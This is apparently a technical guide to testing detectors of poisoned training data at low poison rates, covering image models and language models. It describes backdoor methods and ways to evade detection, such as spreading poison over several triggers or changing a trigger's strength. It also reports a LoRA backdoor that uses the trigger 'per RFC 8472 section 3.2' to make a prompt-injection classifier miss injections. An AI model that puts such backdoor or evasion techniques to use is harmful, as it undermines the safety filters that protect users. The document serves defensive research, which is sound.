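Suppose r is an example of the behaviour the attacker wants. A large positive dot product between the loss gradients g(z) and g(r) means that training on z made the model more likely to produce r, so z is suspicious. Classical influence functions also account for how the gradients change as the weights move. They calculate g(r)ᵀH⁻¹g(z), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. H is far too large to compute for a language model, so methods such as EKFAC and DataInf approximate it.

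The dot product favours samples with large gradients, even if they point in a different direction from the reference gradient. If the reference gradient is (1, 1), a sample with gradient (1, 1) has a dot product of 2, while a sample with gradient (6, 0) has a dot product of 6. Dividing by the lengths of the two gradients gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 for the first sample and 0.71 for the second. LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, uses cosine similarity. A simpler method, representation similarity, compares the model's activations for the two texts and needs no gradients.

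*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) compared influence functions with representation similarity for finding poisoned instructions. Influence functions worked well when the data contained a single trigger, but their accuracy fell significantly as the number of triggers rose, while representation similarity stayed relatively accurate. An attacker could therefore make influence functions less effective by spreading a small amount of poison over several triggers.

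More recent results often give the share of poison near the top of a ranking. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) ranked the training samples of text-summarisation models by the size of their influence. The top 10% contained 71–73% of the poison, and the top 20% contained 87–89%. *f-INE* (2025) estimates influence while allowing for random variation between training runs. In a test where poisoned instructions made a model more negative about Joe Biden, the top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of those instructions, compared with 44% for LESS.

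These rankings are much better than random, but they still flag too much clean data when poison is rare. If a method flags a share f of all samples and the poison rate is p, then precision = recall × p / f. The table applies this formula to a poison rate of 0.1%, assuming recall stays the same.

| Method | Share flagged | Recall | Precision at 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* | 10% | 72% | 0.7% |
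| *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* | 20% | 88% | 0.4% |
| *f-INE* | 20% | 60% | 0.3% |
| LESS | 20% | 44% | 0.2% |

At a poison rate of 0.1%, flagging 10% of the data would give a precision of only 1%, even with perfect recall. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* uses its ranking as a first screen and passes the top 20% of samples to a second filter that examines their meaning. At the same poison rate, the second filter would receive about 227 clean samples for every poisoned one.

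### Results below one percent

The three 2026 studies used poison rates above 1%. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* used about 1.9%, Wu and colleagues used 2% to 10%, and Draganov and colleagues tested their main filters on entirely poisoned sets. Apart from the accidental test with five instructions, these results don't show how detectors perform below 1%.

Some of the error rates should carry over to rarer poison, because GPT-2 and a judge that reads each sample separately both score a text the same way whatever else is in the dataset. Loss is harder to predict, because a model that has seen only a few poisoned samples may not have learned them yet. Their loss could then still be high, and the filter of Wan and colleagues could work better than it did for Wu and colleagues, but the published figures don't show whether it would.

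The best sample-level evidence on text with poison rates below 1% comes from Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data. It is unrelated to the DATE detector above. They mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples with 10,000 ordinary conversations and scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve. Random ranking would score less than 0.01.

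In a harder version, the clean data also included safe replies to harmful requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in subject and style. The table shows results on both versions for several methods applied to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and for three ready-made classifiers of harmful text.

| Method | Ordinary clean data | With safe replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
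| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Product of gradients | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| WildGuard (classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 0.269 | 0.253 |

Representation similarity ranked the unsafe examples almost perfectly among ordinary conversations, but its score fell by two fifths when the clean data included samples on similar subjects, while WildGuard's score hardly changed. Jiao and colleagues found that the methods based on the model's own activations or gradients mistook many of the safe replies for unsafe ones. This confirms that a test needs clean samples on the same subject as the poison, even at a realistic poison rate.

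The high scores come from an easier task than finding a hidden backdoor. The examples were openly unsafe, which is what WildGuard and Llama Guard are built to detect. The other methods started from known unsafe examples held back from the training set. A defender facing an unknown attack would not have such examples. A defender who had caught a triggered input could use it as the reference, as AME does for images, but the benchmark didn't test that.

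A method that ranks samples less accurately can still remove the ones that most affect the model's behaviour. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) presents an attribution method that detected fewer unsafe samples than WildGuard on a dataset of openly harmful text. But when the experimenters removed each method's top 100 samples and retrained the model, attacks succeeded least often with the attribution method. Testers should therefore measure the retrained model's behaviour as well as recall.

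Alber and colleagues tested medical misinformation at 0.001% of training tokens. Their proposed screen checks a finished model's answers against a database of medical relationships, so their results don't show how well a detector could find the false articles in the training data.

### When the share of poison matters

For the backdoors in the 250-document experiments, the number of poisoned samples mattered more than their share of the training data. Draganov and colleagues found the opposite for their attack, which changes a model's attitude to a subject. The attack was as effective with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean samples, and both sets were 40% poisoned.

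The finding comes from one model and one target, with training sets of 5,000 and 10,000 samples, and it doesn't establish the smallest poisoned share that works. If it holds more widely, an owner can weaken this kind of poison by adding clean data, and an attacker has to plant more poisoned samples as the dataset grows. In a set of 50,000, a 40% share would take 20,000 poisoned samples. A 0.1% share would be 50, and a tester should first check that those 50 have any effect.

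## Why results fall to chance

When a detector's precision is close to zero, or it finds no more poison than random flagging would, the tester needs to know why. A new threshold won't help if the poisoned samples look exactly like clean ones, nor will a new detector if the attack never worked. The table lists six possible causes and how to recognize each.

| Cause | What the tester sees |
|---|---|
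| Poison is rare, but the score works | AUROC is high and stays the same as clean data is added, while precision falls |
| The score has too little poison to learn from | AUROC falls towards 0.5 as poison gets rarer, although the attack still works |
| Poisoned samples don't differ individually from clean ones | AUROC is about 0.5 at every poison rate |
| The score points the wrong way | AUROC is well below 0.5 |
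| The threshold rule fails | AUROC is high, but the rule flags no poison or far too much clean data |
| The attack did not take hold | Attack success is close to that of an unpoisoned model |

Most of these signs depend on AUROC, which is uncertain when a test includes few poisoned samples. For a useless score tested on m poisoned samples and many more clean ones, the standard deviation of the AUROC is about 1/√(12m). With 50 poisoned samples, it is about 0.04, so the AUROC of a useless score will usually be between 0.42 and 0.58. With five, the range is 0.25 to 0.75, which is too wide to tell most of the causes apart.

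### A good ranking with low precision

Some detection scores depend only on the sample itself, such as its perplexity under a public model. Adding more clean samples of the same kind doesn't change the AUROC of such a score, but it lowers precision, because a fixed threshold then flags more clean samples and no more poisoned ones.

To check whether the low poison rate is causing the low precision, the tester can keep all the poisoned samples, discard clean ones at random, and recalculate precision from the same scores. If precision rises as much as the higher poison rate predicts and AUROC stays the same, the low poison rate is the cause. The detector then needs a lower false positive rate, which can come from a stricter threshold or a second filter.

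### Scores that weaken as poison gets rarer

Many detectors of poisoned images learn what poison looks like from the suspect dataset. The spectral signatures method, for example, scores samples along the direction in which a class's activations vary most. This works only if the poison causes much of that variation.

Suppose a share e of the class is poisoned, and the poison shifts a sample's activations by a fixed vector of length d. The class mean moves by ed, so the clean samples are centred at a distance ed from it on one side, and the poisoned samples at (1 − e)d on the other. Weighting the squared distances by the size of each group gives the variance that the poison adds along the shift:

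(1 − e)(ed)² + e((1 − e)d)² = e(1 − e)d².

The top singular vector follows the direction with the largest total variance. If clean samples hardly vary along the shift between the clean and poisoned means, the vector can be used to detect the poison only when e(1 − e)d² is greater than the largest clean variance in any direction, where e is the poison rate and d is the size of the shift. The table uses d = 10 and a largest clean variance of 4.

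| Poisoned share of the class | Variance added by the poison | Does the top singular vector find it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Yes |
| 4.2% | 4 | Borderline |
| 1% | 0.99 | No |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | No |

In the last two rows, the vector follows natural variation, such as the background of the photographs. The poisoned and clean images are spread the same way along that direction, so AUROC is about 0.5. Each poisoned image is 10 units from the clean mean, or five times the largest clean standard deviation, but the method misses this because it measures the images along the wrong direction.

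On CIFAR-10, 4.2% of the target class is about 218 poisoned images, or 0.44% of the training set. The 50 images in the running example make up only 1% of the class. Detecting them with the top singular vector would require d to be at least 20, and at a within-class rate of 0.1%, at least 63. The condition that Tran and colleagues proved sufficient is stricter. For this clean variance, it requires a distance of 49 at a within-class rate of 1%.

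K-means, the algorithm behind activation clustering, has a similar limit because it chooses the split that removes the most variance. Separating the poison from the clean samples removes e(1 − e)d². If the clean samples follow a bell curve along their widest direction, cutting them in half there removes 2/π, or 64%, of the variance in that direction, or about 2.5 in the example. With 10% of the class poisoned, separating the poison removes 9, so k-means isolates it. With 1% poisoned, it removes only 0.99, so k-means cuts the clean samples in half instead, and each half contains about half the poison.

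### What whitening changes

SPECTRE's whitening makes the clean variance 1 in every direction. If the clean variance was already 1 along the poison's shift and 4 in another direction, whitening doesn't change the variance the poison adds along the shift, but the total there no longer has to exceed 4 to be the largest.

In an infinitely large class, any added variance would then be enough to reveal the shift, but in a finite class, some directions vary more than others by chance. According to a standard result in random-matrix theory, the top direction reveals a shift only if the added variance is more than about √(k/n), where n is the number of samples and k is the number of activations per sample. For 5,050 images with 512 activations each, the limit is 0.32. The method therefore finds the poison at a within-class rate of 1%, where the added variance is 0.99, but misses it at 0.1%, where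 the added variance is only 0.10.

In this example, whitening lowers the smallest detectable share of poison from about 3% of the class to about 0.3%, or 16 images. This result assumes that the defender knows the clean variances exactly and that the activations follow bell curves. In practice, the defender must estimate the variances from data that include the poison. Reducing k also lowers the detection limit, but a method that keeps only the directions with the most variance may discard the poison's direction before the search begins.

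### Checking whether a better search would help

If AUROC falls towards 0.5 as the tester removes poisoned samples while the attack still works, the detector probably has too few poisoned samples to learn from. The tester, who knows which samples are poisoned, can check this by calculating the shift between the mean clean and poisoned activations and ranking the samples along it. The tester should use half the poisoned samples to calculate the shift and the other half to test the ranking, because a shift calculated from a few samples will overfit them. If the ranking separates the held-out poisoned samples from the clean ones, the activations contain enough information to detect the poison and the detector failed to find it.

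The detector in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* trains 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, estimates how much each image affects the output for every other image, and searches for a group of images with unusually strong effects on one another. In one test with 1.5% poison, ranking images by the estimated effect of the true poisoned group gave an AUROC of 0.98. The detector reached only 0.74 when it had to find the group itself.

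Too much poison can also weaken a learned score. In a test with 5% poison, even the ranking based on the true group had an AUROC of only 0.61. Each random half of the data contained so many poisoned images that a few more or fewer did not change the output. Training the networks on random 30% subsets instead of halves raised the AUROC to 0.99. A tester who sees chance performance at one poison rate should try both higher and lower rates.

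### Poisoned samples that look clean

If AUROC stays near 0.5 even when a tenth or half of the data is poisoned, the detector is probably measuring something that doesn't differ between poisoned and clean samples. For example, the text filters that Draganov and colleagues tested removed about the same small share of samples from wholly poisoned datasets as from clean ones.

When a detector performs at chance, the problem may be its features or how it uses them. To find out which, a tester can train an ordinary classifier on the same features, using labelled clean and poisoned samples, and test it on new ones. The tester can run the attack to generate as many poisoned samples as this requires. If the classifier also performs at chance, a better threshold or search is unlikely to help, though other features might. If the classifier succeeds, the features contain useful information that the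 detector failed to use.

Samples can also look normal individually but be unusual as a group. Any one of 50 favourable hotel reviews may be genuine, but 50 reviews of the same obscure hotel within a week would be suspicious. A detector that scores each review separately can't detect this pattern, however many reviews there are.

### Scores that point the wrong way

An AUROC near zero means the score separates poisoned from clean samples very well, but the detector is flagging the clean ones. Reversing the score changes the AUROC to 1 minus the original. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, flagging high loss on exam questions had an AUROC of 0.029, so flagging low loss would have had an AUROC of 0.971. If the poisoned and clean scores follow bell curves of equal width, the reversed filter would find half the poisoned samples at a false positive rate of 0.37%. At a poison rate of 0.1%, its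 precision would be 12%.

The tester should not report the reversed result as the detector's performance, because a defender would not know which direction to choose. Gao and colleagues found that the right direction for loss depends on the attack. The defender could flag both extremes, but in this example that would double the false positive rate and reduce precision to 6.4%.

The AUROC of a loss filter can also pass through 0.5 as its ranking reverses during training, because a poisoned sample's loss falls as the model learns the trigger. Any score has an AUROC of 0.5 if half the poisoned samples score higher than every clean sample and the other half score lower. The tester should plot the scores of the poisoned samples, if possible at several points in training, before deciding that a score contains no information.

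### Threshold rules that fail

A detector can rank samples well and still flag the wrong ones if its threshold is badly set. In Tamang's CIFAR-10 test at a 10% poison rate, activation clustering found none of the poison, probably because the poisoned cluster exceeded the rule's size limit. A threshold can also be too loose, as when a rule flags 5% of the data however rare the poison is.

To tell whether a detector's scores or its flagging rule caused a failure, the tester can rank the samples by score and flag the top *n*, where *n* is the number of poisoned samples. If this finds 80% of the poisoned samples and the detector's own rule finds none, the rule caused the failure. A defender who doesn't know *n* can still inspect as many of the top-ranked samples as time allows.

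If a detector chooses a suspicious class before ranking samples, the tester should also run the ranking with the correct class supplied. SCAn failed to find the target class in the *SCR* comparison, and that failure alone doesn't show whether it could have ranked the images correctly within that class.

### Attacks that did not take hold

A detector that examines a trained model has little to find if the model didn't learn the backdoor. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, put a patch on images of German traffic signs. At a poison rate of 0.002%, the attack succeeded 1.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a network trained without poison. At 0.01%, it succeeded 88% of the time.

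An unpoisoned model's attack success rate may not be zero, so the tester should compare the poisoned model's rate with it. The unpoisoned rate was 10% on CIFAR-10 in the same paper, which counted test images that already belonged to the target class. Excluding those images, as in the first section's example, avoids this problem.

A model can also learn a backdoor only partly. In the experiments by Tran and colleagues, spectral signatures missed the most poison in the run with the weakest backdoor. A failed attack can't explain why an LLM judge that reads only the raw data performs at chance, because the samples are the same whether or not the attack works.

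### Whether undetectable poison is harmless

Poison works by changing a model, and a detector might be able to measure any change large enough for the attack to succeed. If so, poison too rare to detect would also be too rare to work, and a detector's failure at very low poison rates would do no harm. Esfandiari and colleagues prove a version of this claim for inputs that contain the trigger.

The test compares two networks, one trained on data known to be clean and the other on the suspect data. For each network and each possible label, it calculates a p-value, the share of reference examples that fit their own labels no better than the input fits that label. A label is plausible for a network if its p-value is above a threshold ε. The test flags an input if the two networks have no plausible label in common.

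Suppose the input is an image of a frog with the patch and ε is 0.05. The clean network gives "frog" a p-value of 0.80 and "airplane" 0.01, while the other network gives them 0.02 and 0.70. Only "frog" has a p-value above ε in the clean network, and only "airplane" does in the other, so the test flags the image.

In the proof, an attack is effective on an input if the attacker's label is implausible for the clean network and the only plausible label for the poisoned one. The two networks then have no plausible label in common, so the test must flag the input. The detection guarantee therefore follows almost directly from this definition. For independent clean datasets, the false-alarm probability is at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75% when ε is 0.05. In the patch experiments, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 1.6%.

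The table compares attack success with the share of patched test images that the test flagged, using ε = 0.1.

| Dataset | Poison rate | Attack success rate | Patched images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69.0% | 52.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| Traffic signs | 0.002% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.01% | 87.8% | 72.9% |
| Traffic signs | 0.1% | 99.6% | 97.8% |

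Detection rises and falls with attack success, as the argument implies. The test also works on Witches' Brew, a triggerless attack that slightly alters some training images to make a network misclassify one particular image. At a poison rate of 1.1%, the attack succeeded in 35 of 100 runs. The test had a miss rate of 9% and a false positive rate of 3%.

However, these results don't show that a defender could find the poisoned training samples. The experimenters tested new images that they had patched themselves, but a defender who has not yet seen an attack has no triggered inputs to test. The defender also needs clean training data. In the experiments, this was the same training set without the poison, so comparing the two sets would have revealed every altered image. The test is more useful to an owner who has a trusted older version of a dataset and wants to know whether anyone has tampered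 with the source since.

The lowest poison rates also understate how many poisoned images the networks trained on. On CIFAR-10, 0.002% is a single image, but the experimenters chose new images to patch in every epoch, so over 100 epochs or more a network could have trained on at least 100 different patched images. An attacker who plants one image in a fixed dataset should not expect a success rate of 69%.

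### Evidence from five poisoned images

In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) used fixed numbers of poisoned images and tried to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Their detector examines the model rather than the training data. It uses a small trusted set to make a repaired copy of the model, then searches for a pattern that makes the original model choose a particular class but leaves the repaired copy's answers correct. The detector treats a model as more suspicious the better this pattern works.

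| Dataset | Patched images | Poison rate | Attack success rate | AUROC for detecting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.01% | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 0.008% | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 0.33% | 93% | 0.96 |

The result for 100 ImageNet images fits the argument, since the poison was hard to detect and rarely worked. The result for five CIFAR-10 images contradicts it, because that attack worked more than two thirds of the time even though the detector did little better than chance. With about 20 CIFAR-10 models in each comparison, a useless detector could easily have an AUROC of 0.56.

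This counterexample applies to one detector, which had access only to the model and some trusted images. A different method might recognise the same models, and the AUROCs don't measure how well anyone could find the five images in the training set. But the result shows that a defender can't infer from a failed detection that an attack is harmless.

Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that backdoors are easier to remove when attackers use very little poison. On CIFAR-10, repairing a model whose training data included 10 poisoned images reduced its accuracy by about one percentage point, compared with nearly two when the data included 2,000. Using 500 trusted images, they reduced the success rates of six attacks to 4% or less. An attack designed to resist repair kept a success rate of at least 35%, but it used 1,000 poisoned images and was easy to detect. A model owner who can't find a few poisoned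 images may therefore still be able to remove their effect.

Manoj and Blum (2021) proved in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that, for a family of simple classifiers, the number of poisoned samples a backdoor needs doesn't grow as clean data is added. The poison rate can therefore approach zero while the attack still works, much as Souly and colleagues found with language models.

Spectral detection depends instead on the poisoned share of the class. With the earlier figures for distance and variance, the top singular vector would detect 50 poisoned images in a class of up to about 1,600. Whitening would raise that limit to about 49,000, assuming 512 activations per image. In a class larger than that, the 50 images could still install the backdoor, but both methods would perform at chance.

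### Backdoors that resemble natural features

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that every defence needs assumptions because a trigger can be an ordinary feature. In one experimental attack, computer-generated hats were pasted onto ImageNet photographs of cats, and the labels were left unchanged. The trained network then tended to classify other pictures containing hats as cats. But cats in hats also appear in real photographs, so it is unclear whether a detector should flag such images.

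Some triggers exist without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a network trained on ordinary ImageNet predict "tennis ball", and antlers make a CIFAR-10 network more likely to predict "deer". Without further assumptions, a method that finds backdoors will also find natural features like these.

The paper's own detector assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the average output on samples with a certain feature when the training set contains k other samples with that feature. The strength of the feature is

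s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of one more such sample. If the trigger is stronger than every other feature shared by the same number of samples, and if adding up the effects of individual samples predicts the model's output accurately enough, then the poisoned samples are the unique solution to a certain optimisation problem. Finding the exact solution is generally intractable, so the detector searches for an approximate one.

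The assumption is reasonable because a working backdoor has to raise the output on triggered images from a low value to a high one, so g must rise steeply somewhere. But the detector measures the slope only around one value of k, so it failed in the test with 5% poison. Rare poison may also have to compete with more natural groups of images. Fifty photographs of an unusual dog breed, for example, can strongly affect how a network classifies that breed, and a large dataset contains many such small groups. The experiments used at least 1.5% poison, or 750 images, so they don't show how often the assumption holds for 50 poisoned images.

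### Robust training without finding the poison

Manoj and Blum studied a classifier with two classes and a trigger that never changes the correct answer. They define memorisation capacity as the number of unusual groups of inputs that a classifier can label arbitrarily without changing its answers on ordinary data. In their setting, a backdoor is possible only if this number is at least one for the triggers available to the attacker. Suppose a linear classifier receives 100 numbers per input, but ordinary data vary in only 60 independent directions. An attacker can put a trigger in one of the other 40, where ordinary data do not determine the classifier's answer.

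Manoj and Blum proved that a defender can either train a classifier that resists the backdoor or recognise that the dataset is corrupted. The defender trains the classifier to answer correctly under the worst allowed trigger. If its error on the training set remains high, the data must contain poison; otherwise, the classifier is robust. The proof assumes that the defender knows the full set of possible triggers, can find the classifier with the lowest worst-case error, and has enough data for training error to predict error on new data. Manoj and Blum leave open how well this works for deep networks.

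In the same setting, they proved that filtering poison and training a robust classifier are nearly equivalent problems, so a solution to either gives a solution to the other. But their definition of filtering requires only that the remaining data be clean enough to train a robust classifier. If the defender accepts an error of 1% and only 0.1% of the data is poisoned, a filter that removes nothing satisfies the definition. So when poison is this rare, the theorem doesn't imply that anyone can identify the poisoned samples, though it suggests that a defender who knows the possible triggers may not need to.

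### Knowing that poison is present without finding it

A dataset can contain enough evidence to show that some samples are poisoned but not enough to show which ones. Donoho and Jin (2004) worked out the limits for a simple case in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*. Each sample has one score, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The mean is 0 for clean samples and a higher value, μ, for contaminated ones. Of the n samples, a fraction n^(−β) is contaminated, with β between 1/2 and 1.

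If μ = √(2r ln n), it is possible to tell that contamination is present when r is greater than

β − 1/2, for β up to 3/4, or (1 − √(1 − β))², for larger β.

Reliably identifying the poisoned samples requires r to be greater than β, which is always higher than the limit for detecting that poison is present. With 50 poisoned samples among 50,000, β is 0.64. Detection then requires a shift of about 1.7 standard deviations, and identification requires about 3.7. These limits are exact only for extremely large datasets, so they are a rough guide for 50,000 samples.

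Suppose 1,000 samples in a million are poisoned, and poisoning raises their scores by 2 standard deviations. In a clean dataset of the same size, about 6,210 samples would score more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and this count would itself have a standard deviation of 79. In the poisoned dataset, about 6,512 samples would score above the same threshold. An excess that large, nearly four standard deviations, would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 clean datasets, so the owner could be confident that the dataset contained something unusual. But only about 309 of the 6,512 samples would be poisoned, a precision of 4.7%.

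This calculation relies on knowing the clean distribution accurately. The excess is only 5% of the expected number, so a clean dataset would give the same result if slightly more of its samples scored above 2.5 than the bell curve predicts. Real scores seldom follow a known curve that closely. An owner would need a large trusted dataset from the same source to establish how many high scores are normal.

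## Running a test and acting on the flags

A test of a detector should show whether removing the flagged samples stops the attack, and how much clean data that costs. The steps are:

1. Fix the numbers of poisoned samples before running the detector.
2. Train a model on each poisoned dataset and confirm that the backdoor works.
3. Run the detector on the same data without the poison.
4. Repeat the test with several random seeds.
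5. Set the threshold without using the poison rate or the target class.
6. Include an attack designed to evade the detector.
7. Report recall, the false positive rate and precision, with the counts behind them.
8. Remove the flagged samples, retrain the model and measure attack success again.

### Planting poison that works

Some detectors improve as poison gets rarer and others get worse, so a tester who tries many poison counts can usually find one that makes a favourite method look good. Fixing the counts in advance prevents this.

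A tester who doesn't check that the backdoor works may score a detector on poison that does nothing. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* trained adapters for two Qwen language models to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs that try to take control of a language model. The clean training set had 546 examples. Each poisoned example was an injection labelled "benign" that began with the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. After training on five poisoned examples, the smaller model still recognised all 60 test injections when the trigger preceded them. The adapter trained without poison missed one.

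Five poisoned examples made up 0.9% of the training set but didn't create a backdoor. A tester could have reported this as a test below 1% and wrongly blamed the detector for missing a backdoor. The table shows how attack success rose with the number of poisoned examples.

| Poisoned examples | Attack success, 1.5 billion parameters | Attack success, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0% |
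| 5 | 0% | 26% (3% to 58%) |
| 10 | 2% | 85% (75% to 98%) |
| 15 | 31% | 96% (92% to 100%) |
| 20 | 73% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% |

The figures with ranges, and those for 15 and 20 examples on the smaller model, are averages over three training runs. Five examples had no effect on the smaller model but gave the larger one a backdoor that worked more than half the time in one of three runs, so the tester should check the attack on the model that the owner plans to train. Attack success also depends on the trigger. With a longer trigger made of common words, 25 examples gave the smaller model an average attack success of 79%.

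### Unpoisoned controls and repeated runs

Running a detector on unpoisoned data as a control shows how much clean data it removes. When Qi and colleagues did this with traffic-sign images, spectral signatures flagged 39% of them, and a detector that searches image frequencies flagged 34%. In unpoisoned CIFAR-10, removing the images that spectral signatures flagged and retraining lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 91.3%.

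A single run can also mislead. Over three runs with 0.3% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by the Blend attack, activation clustering had an average recall of 65.6%, with a standard deviation of 46.4 percentage points. Those figures fit two runs that found most of the poison and one that found little or none, so any one run alone would have made the detector look either good or useless. Each run should use a new seed that changes the choice of poisoned samples, the network's starting weights and the order of the training data, and the report should list every run's result beside the average.

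### Setting the threshold as a defender would

In the same comparison, spectral signatures seems to have been given the number of poisoned images, which a defender wouldn't know. On CIFAR-10 with 150 patched images, it flagged about 2,250 images, which is how many it removes when given the correct number. On unpoisoned data it flagged 7,500, as it would if the number were assumed to be 500. A defender who assumed 500 on the poisoned set would have had a precision of at most 2%, instead of 6.7%.

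Guessing the target class can give worse results than not using it. Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks*, filtered 85,511 one-second recordings of spoken commands. The attacker added a quiet clap to some recordings of one word and relabelled them as another. The filter groups recordings by sound, without using the labels, and removes any recording whose label is in the minority in its group.

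In one test, the attacker poisoned about 313 recordings of the word "no", or 0.37% of the training set. The filter removed 99.7% of them and about 5% of the clean recordings, so its precision was roughly 6%. Attack success fell from 99.5% to 0.25%. A variant removed recordings only from the class that seemed most likely to be the target. In most tests it removed far less clean data, but here it chose the wrong class, an error that would not appear in a test where the tester supplied the correct class. The variant left all the poison in place, and attack success after retraining was 97.5%.

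A defender can set the threshold using trusted clean data, for example by choosing the score that only 0.1% of clean reference samples exceed. This needs at least a thousand such samples, and preferably many more. A fixed cutoff on the training loss is less reliable because some clean samples reach losses as low as poisoned ones, as *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) points out.

Another option is to set a budget, the share of data the owner is willing to delete. Huang and colleagues did this with their density score in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), removing the top 10% of captioned images and retraining CLIP from scratch. They report that removing 1% was enough against patch triggers and 5% against the other kinds they tried. If 0.01% of the pairs are poisoned, deleting 1% discards at least 99 clean pairs for each poisoned one, so a budget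 suits an owner who deletes flagged data without inspecting it.

Removing more samples can't make up for a poor ranking. When Li and colleagues replaced TraceGuard's method for setting how much to remove with a fixed 5%, attack success after retraining was 85% for BadCLIP++ and 74% for MP-Nav. Poison made up only about 0.3% and 0.6% of those datasets, so the 5% removed could have included all of it.

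### Including an adaptive attack

A test without an adaptive attack measures recall only against attackers who don't try to evade the detector. The tester should measure both how well the adaptive attack evades detection and how well it works with no defence, because evasion often weakens the backdoor. An attacker who knew about TraceGuard cut its recall on BadCLIP++ from 100% to 1% by changing both the images and the text. But the attack's success rate with no filtering also fell, from 87.4% to 8.1%, so the attacker gained little. Alternative wordings worked better for the Text-Guided Backdoor, raising its success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%.

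An attacker can sometimes evade a detector without knowing anything about it. In the speech experiments, raising the clap's volume from 10% to 50% of the original cut the filter's recall from 99.7% to 0.02%. The louder clap probably made the poisoned recordings sound so alike that they formed their own groups, where most recordings had the attacker's label. A tester can try similar changes to the trigger's strength, size and position in an afternoon.

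### How precisely a test measures recall

Tests below 1% often contain so few poisoned samples that luck has a large effect on recall. If a detector finds x of n poisoned samples, its measured recall is r = x/n. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion, runs between

[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96. The table applies it to several tests with a measured recall of 90%.

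| Poisoned samples | Found | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 150 | 135 | 84% to 94% |
| 500 | 450 | 87% to 92% |

In a test with 50 poisoned samples, a detector that found 45 and another that found 42 could easily be equally good. Even finding all 50 shows only that recall is probably above 93%.

The same formula works for the false positive rate, with clean samples in place of poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10, 47 wrong flags among 49,950 clean images give an interval of 0.071% to 0.125%. With 95% recall and a poison rate of 0.1%, precision is then between 43% and 57%. If a detector flags none of 1,000 clean samples, the interval still reaches 0.38%, so precision could be as low as 20% at the same recall and poison rate.

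Planting 500 poisoned samples in one dataset would narrow the interval for recall but raise the poison rate. Ten runs with 50 different poisoned samples each provide the same number without raising the rate. The tester can't assume the 500 results are independent, because a detector may find nearly all the poison in one run and none in the next, as activation clustering apparently did. When results vary this much, the spread between runs is the better guide to uncertainty.

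### Adding a second check

Suppose a dataset of a million samples contains 500 poisoned ones, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. It flags 450 poisoned samples and about 5,000 clean ones, so its precision is 8%. At a minute per sample, inspecting all the flagged samples would take about 91 hours.

Before inspecting the flagged samples, the owner can run a second check on them and keep only those it also flags. If this check has 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and its errors are independent of the detector's, about 428 poisoned and 250 clean samples remain. Precision rises to 63%, and inspection takes about 11 hours. Recall falls because the second check drops about 22 poisoned samples. Together with the 50 that the detector missed, the owner misses about 72 in all.

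If the owner instead ran both checks on the whole dataset and removed every sample that either one flagged, only two or three poisoned samples would remain. But this would also remove about 54,700 clean samples, for a precision of 0.9%.

The 63% depends on the two checks making errors independently, which is often a poor assumption. An unusual but harmless text may have both a high perplexity and an embedding far from the rest, so checks based on these two measures tend to make the same mistakes. The second check could then have a 5% false positive rate on clean data in general but a much higher one on the clean samples that the first detector flagged. The table also assumes that the second check keeps 428 of the poisoned samples.

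| Share of the detector's false positives that the second check also flags | Clean samples remaining | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 250 | 63% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 30% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 15% |
| 100% | 5,000 | 8% |

In the last row, the second check adds nothing. To find out which row applies, the tester should measure the second check's false positive rate on clean samples that the first detector flagged, not on a random selection. Overlap between the poisoned samples that the two miss does less harm. If the 25 that the second check can't recognise are all among the 50 that the detector already missed, the total missed stays at 50.

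### Retraining after removal

Qi and colleagues removed the flagged samples and retrained a model for every detector they compared. The table shows their results for the Blend attack on CIFAR-10, with 150 poisoned images.

| Detector | Recall | Poisoned images left, on average | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 150 | 93.5% |
| Frequency search | 90.7% | 14 | 33.7% |
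| Spectral signatures | 91.8% | 12 | 7.3% |
| SCAn | 93.1% | 10 | 7.1% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 0 | 2.4% |
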